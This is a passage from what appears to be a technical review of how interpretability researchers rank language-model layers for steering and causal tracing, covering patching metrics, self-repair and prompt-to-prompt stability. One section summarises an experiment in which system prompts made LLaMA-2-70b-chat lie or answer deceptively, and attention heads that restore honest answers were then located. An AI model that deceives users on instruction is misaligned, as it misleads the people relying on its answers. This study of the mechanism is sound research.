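| First prompt: P(right), P(wrong) | 0.40, 0.40 | 0.10, 0.60 | 0.05, 0.01 |
| Second prompt: P(right), P(wrong) | 0.01, 0.60 | 0.10, 0.60 | 0.05, 0.01 |
| Average tracing effect, by probability | **0.33** | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Average tracing effect, by log probability | 0.45 | **0.56** | 0.39 |
| Average tracing effect, by logit difference | 0.25 | 0.28 | **0.70** |

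Each score ranks a different layer first. Layer 10 ranks first by probability because it restores much of the right answer on one prompt, although it does nothing on the other. Layer 15 ranks first by log probability, where a rise from 0.01 to 0.10 counts as much as a rise from 0.10 to 1. Layer 20 ranks first by logit difference, the only score that counts the removal of the wrong answer, although it barely restores the right one.

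Probability and log probability rank the layers identically on any single prompt, since one rises whenever the other does. Their rankings can differ only after averaging over prompts. The logit difference can produce a different ranking even on a single prompt, because it also depends on the probability of the wrong answer.

Zhang and Nanda found a similar disagreement about tokens. They restored MLP outputs throughout the prompt and compared the summed effects at the subject's last token and its middle tokens. With swapped words, the last token had 4.33 times the effect of the middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. With noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the middle tokens had the larger effect by logit difference. Experimenters often rank layers at the last subject token only, and so rely on a result that is stronger by probability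 than by logit difference.

Ranking by probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. If corruption has already lowered the answer's probability to 0.03, a patch can lower it by at most another 0.03. For this reason, Zhang and Nanda missed a head in GPT-2 Small that is known to suppress the right name when they measured probability, but found it when they used the logit difference. The head's probability score was −0.022, just short of their cutoff of about −0.027. Probability is therefore a poor metric for finding the layers that hold a behaviour back.

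Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference, which is also unaffected by components that raise every name's logit equally. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters, uses logits for patching too, because they vary more smoothly than probabilities. The drawback of the logit difference is that the experimenter has to pick a wrong answer to compare with the right one. That choice is partly arbitrary for a behaviour such as refusal, which a model can express in many ways. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* reports both the logit difference and the log probability of each answer. The log probabilities show whether a patch makes one answer more likely or the other less likely.

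### The kind of token being predicted

Some experimenters look for specialised layers without patching a particular answer. They disturb a block of early or late layers and compare how much the model's predictions worsen on two collections of text. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade as Depth Specialization* that the kinds of token in each collection can produce a difference that looks like specialisation. For example, disturbing the early layers might do extra harm on mathematics even if those layers don't specialise in it.

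They compared solutions to school mathematics problems with encyclopedia articles. They moved the output of every layer in the first or last third of the model 20% of the way towards its average, then checked whether the model's top prediction matched the token three places ahead. Damage is the resulting loss of accuracy, and the quantity of interest is

interaction = (early damage on maths − early damage on articles) − (late damage on maths − late damage on articles)

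A positive value looks like early-layer specialisation for mathematics. It was positive in all five models they tested, but in the three that they broke down by token type, it came entirely from whitespace:

| Tokens to predict | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +0.025 | +0.043 | +0.042 |
| Whitespace only | +0.518 | +0.822 | +0.716 |
| Everything except whitespace | −0.025 | −0.033 | −0.016 |

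Whitespace made up 8% to 10% of the tokens to predict in the mathematics solutions and less than 3% in the articles. Disturbing the late layers made a single space the top prediction at 70% to 91% of positions in the mathematics text, whatever the correct token was, so accuracy on whitespace in that text rose from about 0.02 to between 0.79 and 0.95. The early layers therefore appeared specialised only because disturbing the late layers accidentally raised accuracy on whitespace.

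In checking this explanation, Li and colleagues found the whitespace effect in every quarter of the text, so it did not come only from the final answers. When they deliberately misclassified every token that starts with a space as whitespace, the effect shrank to about an eighth of its size but was still the largest positive one. It also appeared in a continuous score based on logits. When they gave both collections the same mix of token types as the articles, the result changed sign in two of the three models. In Gemma, it stayed slightly positive because the whitespace effect outweighed everything else even with whitespace at 2.7% of tokens.

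They also devised a test that flags risky comparisons before anyone runs a model, using only how each tokenizer splits the two texts. The pairs of collections it rated high or medium risk produced 14 positive results, all of which turned negative without whitespace. Replication across models is therefore weak evidence of specialisation, because the mix of tokens replicates too.

Causal tracing usually scores one chosen answer, so whitespace is unlikely to distort it in the same way. However, if an experimenter scores one behaviour by a letter, as in CAA's multiple-choice questions, and another by a word or a number, their layer rankings might differ because the model produces letters and words in different layers. Scoring both behaviours with the same type of answer would remove that explanation.

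### When gradient estimates give the wrong order

Attribution patching can also change the ranking. Zhang and Wang measured its errors and tested a correction that adds the second-derivative term missing from the estimate, ½ δᵀHδ, where δ is the change in the activations and H is the matrix of second derivatives. For example, if the score is a² and a patch moves a from 1 to 2, the true effect is 3. The gradient at 1 is 2, so the estimate is 2. The second derivative is also 2, and the correction adds half of it, which gives 3. In a real model H is far too large to write out, but the correction needs only the product Hδ. The experimenter can get this by multiplying the gradient by δ and differentiating the result, which takes one extra backward pass. For large changes, the experimenter can split δ into smaller steps and correct each one.

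The table gives Zhang and Wang's average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | With correction | With correction in five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
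| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

The correction mostly works well on the name task, though in Pythia-410M a single step overshoots and doubles the error. On factual recall, the errors are large in all five models tested, from 42% to 69%, and the correction removes little of them. The type of corruption may contribute, since Zhang and Wang swapped names in the name task but inserted a random token in the factual prompts. But this can't fully explain the difference, because they also used random tokens in a number-comparison task, where the errors ranged from 7% to 44%.

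Estimates can be far off in size and still rank attention heads mostly in the right order. Zhang and Wang compared the estimated and exact rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. It ranged from 0.35 in Pythia-410M to 0.72 for facts in Gemma-2-2B, where the estimate's error was 52%. If there are no ties, these values mean that about 68% and 86% of all pairs of heads are in the right order, compared with 50% by chance. Individual heads can still be badly misranked. One head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by the estimate, which was 4.4 times too small. The correction moved it up to 12th.

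Those rankings are of heads, but Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, compared estimated and exact effects for layers. They studied two models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. They altered the instructions in five ways, from using a synonym to deleting the text, and patched the attention output in selected layers. The rank correlation between estimated and exact effects was 0.972 for GR00T N1.7 and 0.097, almost no correlation, for π0.5.

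Some of attribution patching's worst errors in π0.5 were on instructions with a reversed direction, such as "right" instead of "left". At four layers, its estimate was close to zero or slightly positive, while the effect measured by exact patching was clearly negative. Leaving out these instructions raised the correlation only to 0.251. The estimates were also too small in the earliest layers, perhaps because there are more layers between the patch and the output, and each can add to the error. If estimates are generally too small in early layers, attribution patching would tend to rank those layers too low.

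These robot models differ from ordinary language models, and Wulff and Cangelosi scored errors in predicted movements rather than answers. Still, nobody could have known beforehand that the estimate would work for one model and fail for the other. Checking a sample of layers with exact patching would reveal the failure.

### Later layers that compensate

Exact measurements can mislead too, when later layers make up for part of what the experimenter corrupts. Researchers call this kind of backup self-repair.

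McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, compared two measures of a layer's importance in a 32-layer Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 factual prompts. They first calculated each layer's direct effect, which is how much its own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. They then replaced that output with one from another prompt and measured how far the logit fell. For most layers and prompts, the fall was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because the replacement also deprives later layers of useful input. On one prompt, for example, when they replaced the attention output of layer 18, the attention part of layer 20 contributed more than before, which made the fall smaller.

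Late MLPs, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also compensated by lowering it less when an earlier layer no longer raised it. At middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, also found self-repair in several model families when they replaced single attention heads on ordinary text. For example, if a head contributes 0.5 to the right token's logit but replacing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up the other 0.3. The amount of repair varied widely from token to token, and sometimes the right token's logit rose after the replacement.

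Some of this repair comes from rescaling, without any other component taking over. Before the model computes its logits, it divides the final residual stream by a measure of the stream's size. Replacing a head tends to make the stream smaller, so the division leaves the other components' contributions larger. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offsets roughly 30% of a head's direct effect, though they consider the figure only a rough indication.

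They considered self-repair too irregular to have a single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that there is one. In their account, some later units oppose an earlier unit all the time, and when the experimenter weakens the earlier signal, the opposition weakens in proportion. They write this as

contribution of the later unit = own + γλ

Here λ is the strength of the earlier signal: 1 in the clean run, 0 when the signal is removed, and −1 when it is swapped for its opposite. The constant "own" is the part of the later unit's contribution that does not depend on the signal. A later unit with a negative γ is a counterweight. With own = 1 and γ = −2 (invented values), its contribution is −1 in the clean run, +1 without the signal and +3 after a swap. The apparent repair is therefore 2 when the signal is removed and 4 when it is swapped, although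 the unit follows the same rule in both experiments.

Ahmad and colleagues tested this on true-or-false questions in four models. Of the 81 later units that the signal could reach, 68 responded in proportion to it, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the results at two others to within about 9% of each unit's range. The researchers had chosen units that promote or suppress words like "true" and "false", so the share of counterweights may not be typical.

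*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) suggests that counterweights are only part of the explanation. As the experimenters removed ten heads from Pythia-410M one at a time, heads that suppress copied words almost completely stopped doing so, as the counterweight account predicts. Some backup heads contributed more after the full removal, but not when the experimenters cut only the direct connection to them, so they seem to depend on a more indirect signal.

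Self-repair matters for choosing layers mainly if it changes their order. Rushing and Nanda expect the most important components to stay at the top, because their scores are so far ahead of the rest that even a large reduction would leave them there. Components near the cutoff may move above or below it. Their expectation is less reassuring for steering, where the choice is often between several middle layers with similar scores. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) offers a way to find backup components by removing the main ones first, then measuring which of the others have become important.

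If the counterweight account is correct, units that oppose a signal in proportion to its strength should also oppose a steering vector that strengthens that signal. Two layers with equal tracing effects could then need different steering strengths, depending on how many counterweights lie above each.

### Layers that work only in combination

Scoring layers one at a time also misses their combined effects. Liu (2026) tested for these in *In-Context Fixation*, using Pythia-1B, which has 16 layers. The prompts contained eight examples, all labelled "cat", followed by a description of a dog. The model answered "cat", although it often answered "dog" when the examples had correct, mixed labels. Liu copied attention outputs from the run with correct labels into the run with only "cat" labels and measured how much of the lost probability of "dog" was restored.

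When Liu patched one layer at a time, layer 7 recovered 47.8%, layer 11 42.4% and layer 10 25.9%. No other layer reached 11%. Liu then tried all 560 possible sets of three layers. The average set recovered 18.0%, and only about eight sets (1.4%) recovered more than 80%.

The three layers with the highest individual scores made the second-best set, which recovered 113.5%, so the single-layer ranking was a much better guide here than choosing at random. But the best set, layers 7, 8 and 11, recovered 125.4%. Layer 8 matters far more alongside the other two than on its own. If the layers' effects added up, this set would have recovered at most 47.8 + 42.4 + 11 = 101.2%, so at least 24 percentage points came from combining them.

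A recovery above 100% means the model favours "dog" more strongly when patched than when given correct labels. A recovery of 125.4% is therefore better than 113.5% if the aim is to push the answer as far as possible, but worse if the aim is to restore normal behaviour.

Single-layer scores were a much worse guide in Llama-3.2-1B, which also has 16 layers. Patching the top five layers together recovered 89.2%, but the best single layer recovered only 6.7%, which on its own might suggest that no layer matters much for this behaviour. The five individual effects would add up to at most 5 × 6.7 = 33.5%, so most of the recovery appeared only when the layers were patched together.

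One reason for such results is that the rest of the run is still corrupted. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied an 8-billion-parameter model that switches from English to French after a certain Latin phrase. When they restored MLP outputs one layer at a time, layers 5 to 30 all scored between −5% and −20%, as if they suppressed French. They attribute these negative scores to the mismatch between the clean output and its corrupted surroundings rather than to real suppression. A ranking by these scores would wrongly mark 26 of the model's 32 layers as harmful.

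Restoring several layers at once reduces the mismatch, because less corrupted information enters between them. This probably partly explains why windows of neighbouring layers produce sharper peaks. In Zhang and Nanda's tests on GPT-2 XL, the window's peak was 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the single-layer effects. But windows help only when the layers that act together are close to each other. Liu's top five layers in Llama were 7, 9, 10, 14 and 15, and no window of five neighbouring layers contains more than three of them.

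Testing every combination is feasible only for small models. A model with 16 layers has 560 possible sets of three, while GPT-2 XL, with 48 layers, has 17,296 sets of three and 1.7 million sets of five. The single-layer ranking can narrow the search. In Pythia-1B, layer 7 had the highest individual score and was in all ten of the best sets. Fixing it and varying the other two layers would have left 105 sets to test, including the best one. In Llama, where even the best layer scored only 6.7%, there is less reason to trust this shortcut.

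## Are the same layers relevant for every prompt that shows a behaviour?

A layer ranking usually comes from an average over many prompts, but a steering vector has to work on each individual prompt. The average describes all the prompts if the same layers matter for each of them. When the relevant layers vary between prompts, two researchers using the same model and method can get different rankings because they wrote different prompts.

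### Measuring agreement between prompts

Rank stability here means how closely the layer rankings from different prompts agree. Suppose a researcher tests 200 prompts, and the tracing effect peaks at layer 8 for half of them and at layer 20 for the other half. The effects below are invented. To keep the example small, prompts that peak at the same layer have identical values, and the model has only five layers worth testing.

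| | Layer 4 | Layer 8 | Layer 14 | Layer 20 | Layer 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First kind of prompt | 0.10 | **0.70** | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Second kind of prompt | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.55 | **0.80** | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.05 | 0.40 | **0.55** | 0.50 | 0.20 |

Spearman's rank correlation compares two whole curves. It is 1 if two prompts put the layers in the same order, about 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For n layers without ties, where d is the difference between a layer's two ranks,

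ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

In order from layer 4 to layer 26, the ranks are 4, 1, 2, 3, 5 for the first kind of prompt and 5, 4, 2, 1, 3 for the second. The squared differences add up to 18, so ρ = 1 − 108/120 = 0.10. Two prompts of the same kind have a correlation of 1. The average over all pairs is about 0.55, but no pair has that correlation, so the researcher should look at the spread of the correlations as well as their average.

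Someone who plans to steer at only a few layers may care more about the top of the ranking. The Jaccard index divides the number of layers that appear in both top-k lists by the number that appear in either. Here the top two are layers 8 and 14 for one kind of prompt and layers 20 and 14 for the other, which gives 1/3. Some overlap is expected by chance, since two random sets of five layers from a 32-layer model share 0.8 layers on average. The index also ignores how far apart layers are, treating layers 17 and 18 as no more similar than layers 17 and 40, so the distance between the peaks is worth reporting too.

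Split-half agreement instead tests the average across prompts. The researcher divides the prompts into two random halves, ranks the layers in each half and correlates the two rankings. In the example, both halves produce the order 14, 20, 8, 26, 4 as long as prompts of the first kind make up between 42% and 58% of each half. About 98% of random splits meet this condition, so the correlation is almost always exactly 1.

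A bootstrap gives an interval for the peak layer. The researcher draws 200 prompts with replacement from the original 200, finds the layer where their average peaks, and repeats this thousands of times. About 99% of these draws would peak at layer 14, so a 95% interval would contain only that layer.

The ranking is excellent by the last two measures, yet no prompt peaks at layer 14. Layer 14 may still be a sensible place to steer, because it recovers 0.55 on every prompt, while layers 8 and 20 each recover little on half of them. If layer 14 had recovered only 0.30, layer 20 would have ranked first with an average of 0.50, and a researcher who looked only at the average would have neglected half the prompts.

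Spearman's correlation can also overstate how similar two prompts' curves are. Residual-stream curves at the last token tend to rise with depth whatever the prompt, so a curve that rises mostly around layer 10 and one that rises mostly around layer 30 can rank the layers identically, giving a correlation of 1. Comparing the first layer at which each curve exceeds 0.5 would reveal the difference.

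Neighbouring layers tend to have similar scores, so a 48-layer curve contains fewer than 48 independent data points, and an ordinary significance test would overstate significance. *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026) correlates patching curves with other layer-by-layer measures and accounts for the dependence between layers with a moving-block bootstrap, which resamples runs of adjacent layers together.

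### Sampling noise and real differences

Two prompt sets can give different layer rankings because of sampling noise or because their prompts depend on different layers. Using more prompts reduces only the sampling noise.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured how much patching effects vary from prompt to prompt in GPT-2 Small. They patched connections between components, such as the one from a head to a later MLP, and computed each effect exactly. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. With attribution patching, which estimates the effects, it often exceeded the mean because estimation error added to the variation.

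Suppose that, across 400 prompts, layer 12 has an average effect of 0.30 and layer 16 has an average effect of 0.24, both with a standard deviation of 0.15. The standard error of each average is 0.15/√400 = 0.0075, so there is little doubt that layer 12 has the higher average. But if the two effects vary independently and follow a normal distribution, layer 12 has the larger effect on only about 61% of individual prompts. Testing 4,000 prompts would make the averages more precise but would not change the 61%.

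If the experimenter corrupts prompts by swapping words, running the same prompt again gives the same curve, so all the variation between curves comes from the prompts. Corrupting with noise adds random variation, which shrinks when the experimenter averages over several draws of the noise.

Split-half agreement helps to tell noise from real differences. Because each half contains only half the prompts, the correlation r between the halves understates the reliability of the full set. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for this:

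reliability = 2r / (1 + r)

*The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) uses this formula for a different question, which is whether irrelevant text in the prompt disturbs different models on the same test questions. On one benchmark the average split-half correlation was 0.73, which corresponds to a reliability of 0.84. The next step is to work out how far noise alone would lower a correlation between two sets of measurements:

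observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

For layers, a researcher could apply this to two ways of wording the same task. Suppose the average curve for each wording has a reliability of 0.81 and the two curves correlate at 0.45. If the wordings had the same underlying curve, noise would lower the correlation only to 0.81. The estimated true correlation is 0.45/0.81, or about 0.56, so most of the disagreement is real. Both formulas are meant for ordinary correlations and only approximate for ranks.

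Researchers have rarely measured whether layer rankings agree between two halves of a prompt set, or between different wordings of the same prompts. There is evidence that causal effects peak at different layers for different prompts. Hase and colleagues, for example, found that the peak layer varied across 652 facts in GPT-J. Most of the relevant work compares attention heads or circuits (the sets of components and connections that a model uses for a task). These comparisons probably understate how much the relevant layers overlap, since a model can use different heads in the same layer for two prompts.

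### Memorised phrases and recalled facts

One small experiment on GPT-2 XL compares layers across about 40 prompts of three kinds. Some are strings the model can complete from memory without understanding them, such as ".co.uk" or the digits of pi. Others are stock phrases in plain English, such as "From Wikipedia, the free encyclopedia". The rest require a fact, such as the capital of Wales. In each prompt, the experimenter corrupts a single token with noise and restores the residual stream.

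The depth of the handoff to the last token differs between the three kinds:

| Kind of prompt | Layers where the information moves to the last token (of 48) |
|---|---|
| Memorised strings | about 7–13 |
| Stock phrases in English | about 15–22 |
| Facts | about 25–35 |

The range for facts fits the results of Meng and colleagues, whose largest attention effect at the last token was centred on layer 32. An average over the three kinds would climb slowly from layer 7 to layer 35, although each kind climbs over a much shorter range.

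The reason for the difference is less certain. The fact prompts tend to have more words between the corrupted token and the end, though a few checks suggested that this distance hardly matters. The model is also more confident about memorised strings, and the experiment can't fully separate the effect of confidence from the effect of the task. Still, all these prompts have one obvious next word, so a researcher could easily put them in the same test set. A vector added at the last token in layer 20 would then come after the handoff for a memorised string but before it for a fact.

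### Different wordings of one task

Méloux and colleagues tested how much circuits change with the prompts. They used gradient estimates to find the most important connections in GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, then compared the resulting circuits by their Jaccard index. The average index was 0.561 when they resampled the prompts with a bootstrap and 0.799 when they paraphrased them. For circuits of equal size, that means two circuits share about 72% and 89% of their connections, respectively.

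Drawing the same prompts again changes the circuit more than rewording them does, which seems odd. One reason may be that the averages cover different tasks. Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the prompts for subject–verb agreement, where the model has to continue "The book on the table" with a singular verb, because they considered these prompts too simple.

Wording also matters a great deal on that task. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, generated 1,000 such prompts from several sentence templates and found a separate circuit in GPT-2 Small for each prompt. The templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within a group but shared almost no connections across groups. The circuits also depended on the template in two other tasks and in Pythia-160M.

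Wu and colleagues distinguish this from the variation between samples of prompts from the same template. A better gradient estimate reduced the variation between samples in many of their tests, but no estimate can merge two circuits that are really different. They conclude that it may be impossible to find one circuit for a whole task, and that the effect of steering a circuit is hard to predict on unseen templates. In one example, they patched in a circuit from another sentence to encourage a plural verb, but the model favoured the singular.

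This matters more for editing particular connections than for adding a vector to the residual stream, which every later component can read. But it is still a reason not to rank layers using only one template.

The kind of rewording that matters also differs between models. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced circuits for the John-and-Mary task without patching. The circuits for individual prompts formed distinct clusters. They depended heavily on the order of the names in GPT-2 and on smaller changes of wording in Pythia-160M. A researcher who varies only the names in a prompt set could therefore miss the changes that alter the circuit.

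Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. This threshold does not suit short lists of layers. Two top-five lists that share four layers have an index of 4/6 = 0.67, so only identical lists would pass. Two top-ten lists that share nine layers would pass, with an index of 9/11 = 0.82.

### Demonstrations and instructions

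Prompts can present the same task in different ways. To get the capital of Egypt, a user can give examples ("Japan: Tokyo, Chile: Santiago, Egypt:") or an instruction ("Map a country to its capital city"). *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) compared examples with instructions on about 50 simple tasks.

They recorded each attention head's average output on prompts that the model answered correctly. They then patched that average into prompts that gave no useful information about the task, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. For demonstrations, the uninformative prompts had shuffled answers. For instructions, they contained random tokens, unrelated text or an instruction for another task. The function vector is the sum of the outputs of the 20 heads with the largest average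 effect across tasks. Adding it to the residual stream of another prompt can make the model perform the task.

Demonstrations and instructions shared 7 of their top 20 heads in the two versions of Llama-3.2-3B and 4 in the two versions of Llama-3.1-8B. These overlaps are small, but chance would give fewer than one shared head. Instructions also had weaker, more spread-out effects, so their top 20 probably include more heads that only just made the list.

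Part of the disagreement may come from how the prompts were corrupted, because shuffling the answers removes different information than replacing the instruction with meaningless text does. For the instruction prompts, however, neither the choice of uninformative text nor the length of the instruction changed the top heads much.

The layers differed less than the heads between the two presentations, at least in some models. In the base models, which were not trained to follow instructions, the heads found only with instructions were on average several layers deeper than those found with demonstrations. In the versions trained to follow instructions, the average depths were almost the same. When Davidson and colleagues added the two function vectors at various pairs of layers, adding both at the same layer often worked best. So the two presentations may depend on different heads without needing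 different layers for steering.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, looked for what prompts with examples and prompts with instructions have in common, using 13 models and 17 simple tasks. They identified the vocabulary words that each attention head's output most promotes. Some heads promote words that describe the task. For example, on prompts about capitals, a head in layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes "cities", whether the prompt contains examples or an instruction. In that model, the two kinds of prompt shared an average of 73% of these heads.

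The figure is much higher than the 4 out of 20 for the same model in the earlier study, but the two figures measure different things. Davidson and colleagues chose heads by their effect on the answer, whereas Yang and colleagues chose heads whose output matched a list of words describing the task. The second method favours the part of the mechanism least likely to depend on format. Yang and colleagues also compared only prompts that led to correct answers.

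They then used patching to check that the heads matter. They averaged the heads' outputs over one style of prompt, scaled them up and inserted them into a prompt that contained only the query, such as "Japan:". Outputs from demonstrations and from instructions had similar effects, but outputs from a related task, such as naming the currency, did not work. The heads recovered between about 10% and 90% of the model's performance, depending on the task, so for some tasks most of the mechanism must be elsewhere.

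The same heads also help explain why one wording works better than another. Prompts that the model answered correctly activated more of these heads, and more strongly. When Yang and colleagues strengthened the heads on prompts that had failed, some answers became correct. The same layers can therefore matter for two prompts that need different amounts of steering.

### Stable layers with unstable directions

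The steering vector may differ between formats even if the ranking stays the same. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) extracted function vectors for seven relations, such as "opposite of", from Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The demonstrations came in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple choice.

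Patching activations from one format into another identified the same important heads as before. But the vectors these heads produced for the same relation were nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice questions, so the same heads carried different content in each format.

In one test, Llama-3.1-70B was given a prompt that mixed opposites with French translations and had to continue "salty". A vector from open-ended English examples raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. A vector from multiple-choice examples raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points, because it encoded the format of the answers. This is a concern for CAA, which takes its vectors from multiple-choice questions and often applies them to open-ended replies.

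Opiełka and colleagues also selected heads whose outputs were similar for the same relation in all three formats. The vectors from these heads raised "sweet" by 35 to 54 points, whichever format they came from. They were weaker than the ordinary function vectors when the formats matched, but more consistent when they didn't. The two sets of heads barely overlapped but were in similar layers, so ranking the layers could not have shown which set to use.

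### Testing whether a choice transfers

A researcher can also choose the layers on some prompts and test them on others, without using correlations. Wang (2026) did this in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* with prompts that redefine a word, for example by stating that "small" means "big". For each of five small models, Wang split the prompts at random 200 times, each time using one part to choose where to patch and the other to measure the effect.

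Wang measured how much more patching three tokens recovered than patching the best two. In four models with 32 prompts each, this advantage was about as large on held-out prompts as when Wang chose and measured on the same prompts. In the fifth model, which had only 14 usable prompts, it fell from 0.36 to 0.19. Such a test can show that a choice works on new prompts, but those prompts might still have led to a different choice.

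Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) ran an early and more demanding transfer test in *Localizing Lying in Llama*. They asked LLaMA-2-70b-chat whether simple statements were true, using one system prompt that told it to be honest and another that told it to lie. They then copied attention outputs from the honest run into the lying run at the last 25 tokens, five layers at a time. Patching layers 19 to 23 raised the share of correct answers from 2% to 63%.

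They then left out one head at a time, using 50 statements about science and a single pair of prompts, and found 46 heads in these layers that lowered accuracy when left out. Patching only those 46 heads gave correct answers for 83% of the full set of science statements, more than patching all the heads in the five layers. Some of the other heads may have made the honest answer less likely.

Campbell and colleagues tested the same 46 heads on other topics and other instructions to lie. The table, calculated from their results, shows the share of the accuracy gap between lying and honest runs that the patch closed. The question and the first words of the model's reply are the same throughout.

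| Instruction to the lying model | Science | Cities | Companies | Animals | Inventions | Elements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original lying prompt | 86% | 81% | 72% | 69% | 33% | 62% |
| Answer "in a deceptive manner" | 91% | 89% | 99% | 80% | 71% | 69% |
| Answer "in an inaccurate manner" | 44% | 60% | 28% | 39% | 34% | 18% |

The heads transfer well to the instruction to be deceptive, even better than to the prompt Campbell and colleagues used to select them. They transfer much less well to the instruction to be inaccurate, even though the model gives mostly wrong answers under both instructions. The effect of patching also depends on how the reply begins. With the "inaccurate" instruction, patching brought accuracy on companies to 29.5% when the reply began with "Oh that's an easy one!", and to 77.5% when it began with "Sure thing, I can follow your instructions."

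Campbell and colleagues did not repeat the search for each instruction. The weak results could mean that the model relies on other layers when it is merely told to be inaccurate, or on other heads in the same layers. Patching layers 19 to 23 in full under that instruction, then the neighbouring blocks, would help distinguish these explanations.

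## Are the same layers relevant for different behaviours and models?

A researcher who ranks layers for refusal and then for sycophancy may find the same layers at the top of both lists. The two behaviours might share a mechanism, such as one that estimates what the user wants to hear. Or these layers might matter for almost everything the model does, like the first MLP of GPT-2, which scores highly on any task. The rankings alone can't distinguish these explanations, and in the second case a high rank is not evidence of a specific role in refusal.

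### Removing what one task needs and testing another

Cross-ablation can distinguish between the two explanations. Ablating a component means removing its contribution, usually by setting its output to zero or replacing that output with an average or with its value on another prompt. In cross-ablation, researchers ablate the components that one task needs and measure accuracy on other tasks, including at least one unrelated to the first.

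Suppose the researcher removes the layers that rank highest for sums written in digits. The table shows invented losses of accuracy, in percentage points:

| Explanation | Sums in digits | Sums in words | Choosing a pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|
| The layers do arithmetic | 60 | 55 | 5 |
| The layers matter for everything | 60 | 55 | 58 |

Performance on sums written in words would drop equally under both explanations, so only the pronoun task distinguishes them. Removing any part of a model does some damage, so the researcher should also remove a random set of parts of the same size for comparison.

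### Circuits that are consistent but not specific

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) ran cross-ablations on six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The tasks were two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, John-and-Mary sentences, questions about the colour of an object in a passage, and the easy and the hard questions from a set of science exams.

For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they used gradients to estimate the effect of patching each part of the model, and kept the top 10% of parts as that prompt's circuit. A task's circuit is the set of parts that appear in at least half of its prompts' circuits. They did this once with whole MLPs and attention heads (components) as the parts, and once with individual MLP neurons.

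They then measured two properties. Reuse is the share of a single prompt's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit, so it shows how consistent the circuit is from prompt to prompt. The specificity gap for a task is

specificity gap = accuracy lost after removing the task's own circuit − average accuracy lost after removing another task's circuit

A gap of zero means that removing another task's circuit does as much harm as removing the task's own. Of the two gradient methods used, one averages the gradient over several steps between the corrupted and the clean input (integrated gradients), and the other changes the rules for computing the gradient (relevance patching).

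| | Components | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median reuse, integrated gradients | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median reuse, relevance patching | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, integrated gradients | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity gap, relevance patching | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

The same components recur across prompts, but they are hardly specific to the task. Neurons are much more specific, but few recur. Li and Subramani found similar results when they replaced outputs with averages instead of zeros.

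In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components were in the circuits of all six tasks. These were 14 MLPs, half of the model's total, and three attention heads. One head attends mainly to the marker at the start of the text, and the other two attend to whichever tokens matter for the task. The circuits were generally not specific to their tasks, but addition was a partial exception. When Li and Subramani removed only the components that addition did not share with another task, the model lost 95% of its accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

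Some of the overlap between tasks follows from the small number of components. In the two Gemma models, MLPs made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the circuits found with integrated gradients. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, of which 26 are MLPs, so a circuit containing 10% of the components has about 23. Two circuits of that size made up almost entirely of MLPs must overlap heavily, whatever the tasks are.

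The small gap for relevance patching is also hard to interpret, because the gap can't be large if removing a task's own circuit does little harm. On average, removing a component circuit found with this method lowered accuracy more than removing a random set did, but only by 11% of the original accuracy, compared with 56% for integrated gradients.

Changing the method also altered the circuit more than changing the task did. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard index of only 0.23, while the integrated gradients circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56.

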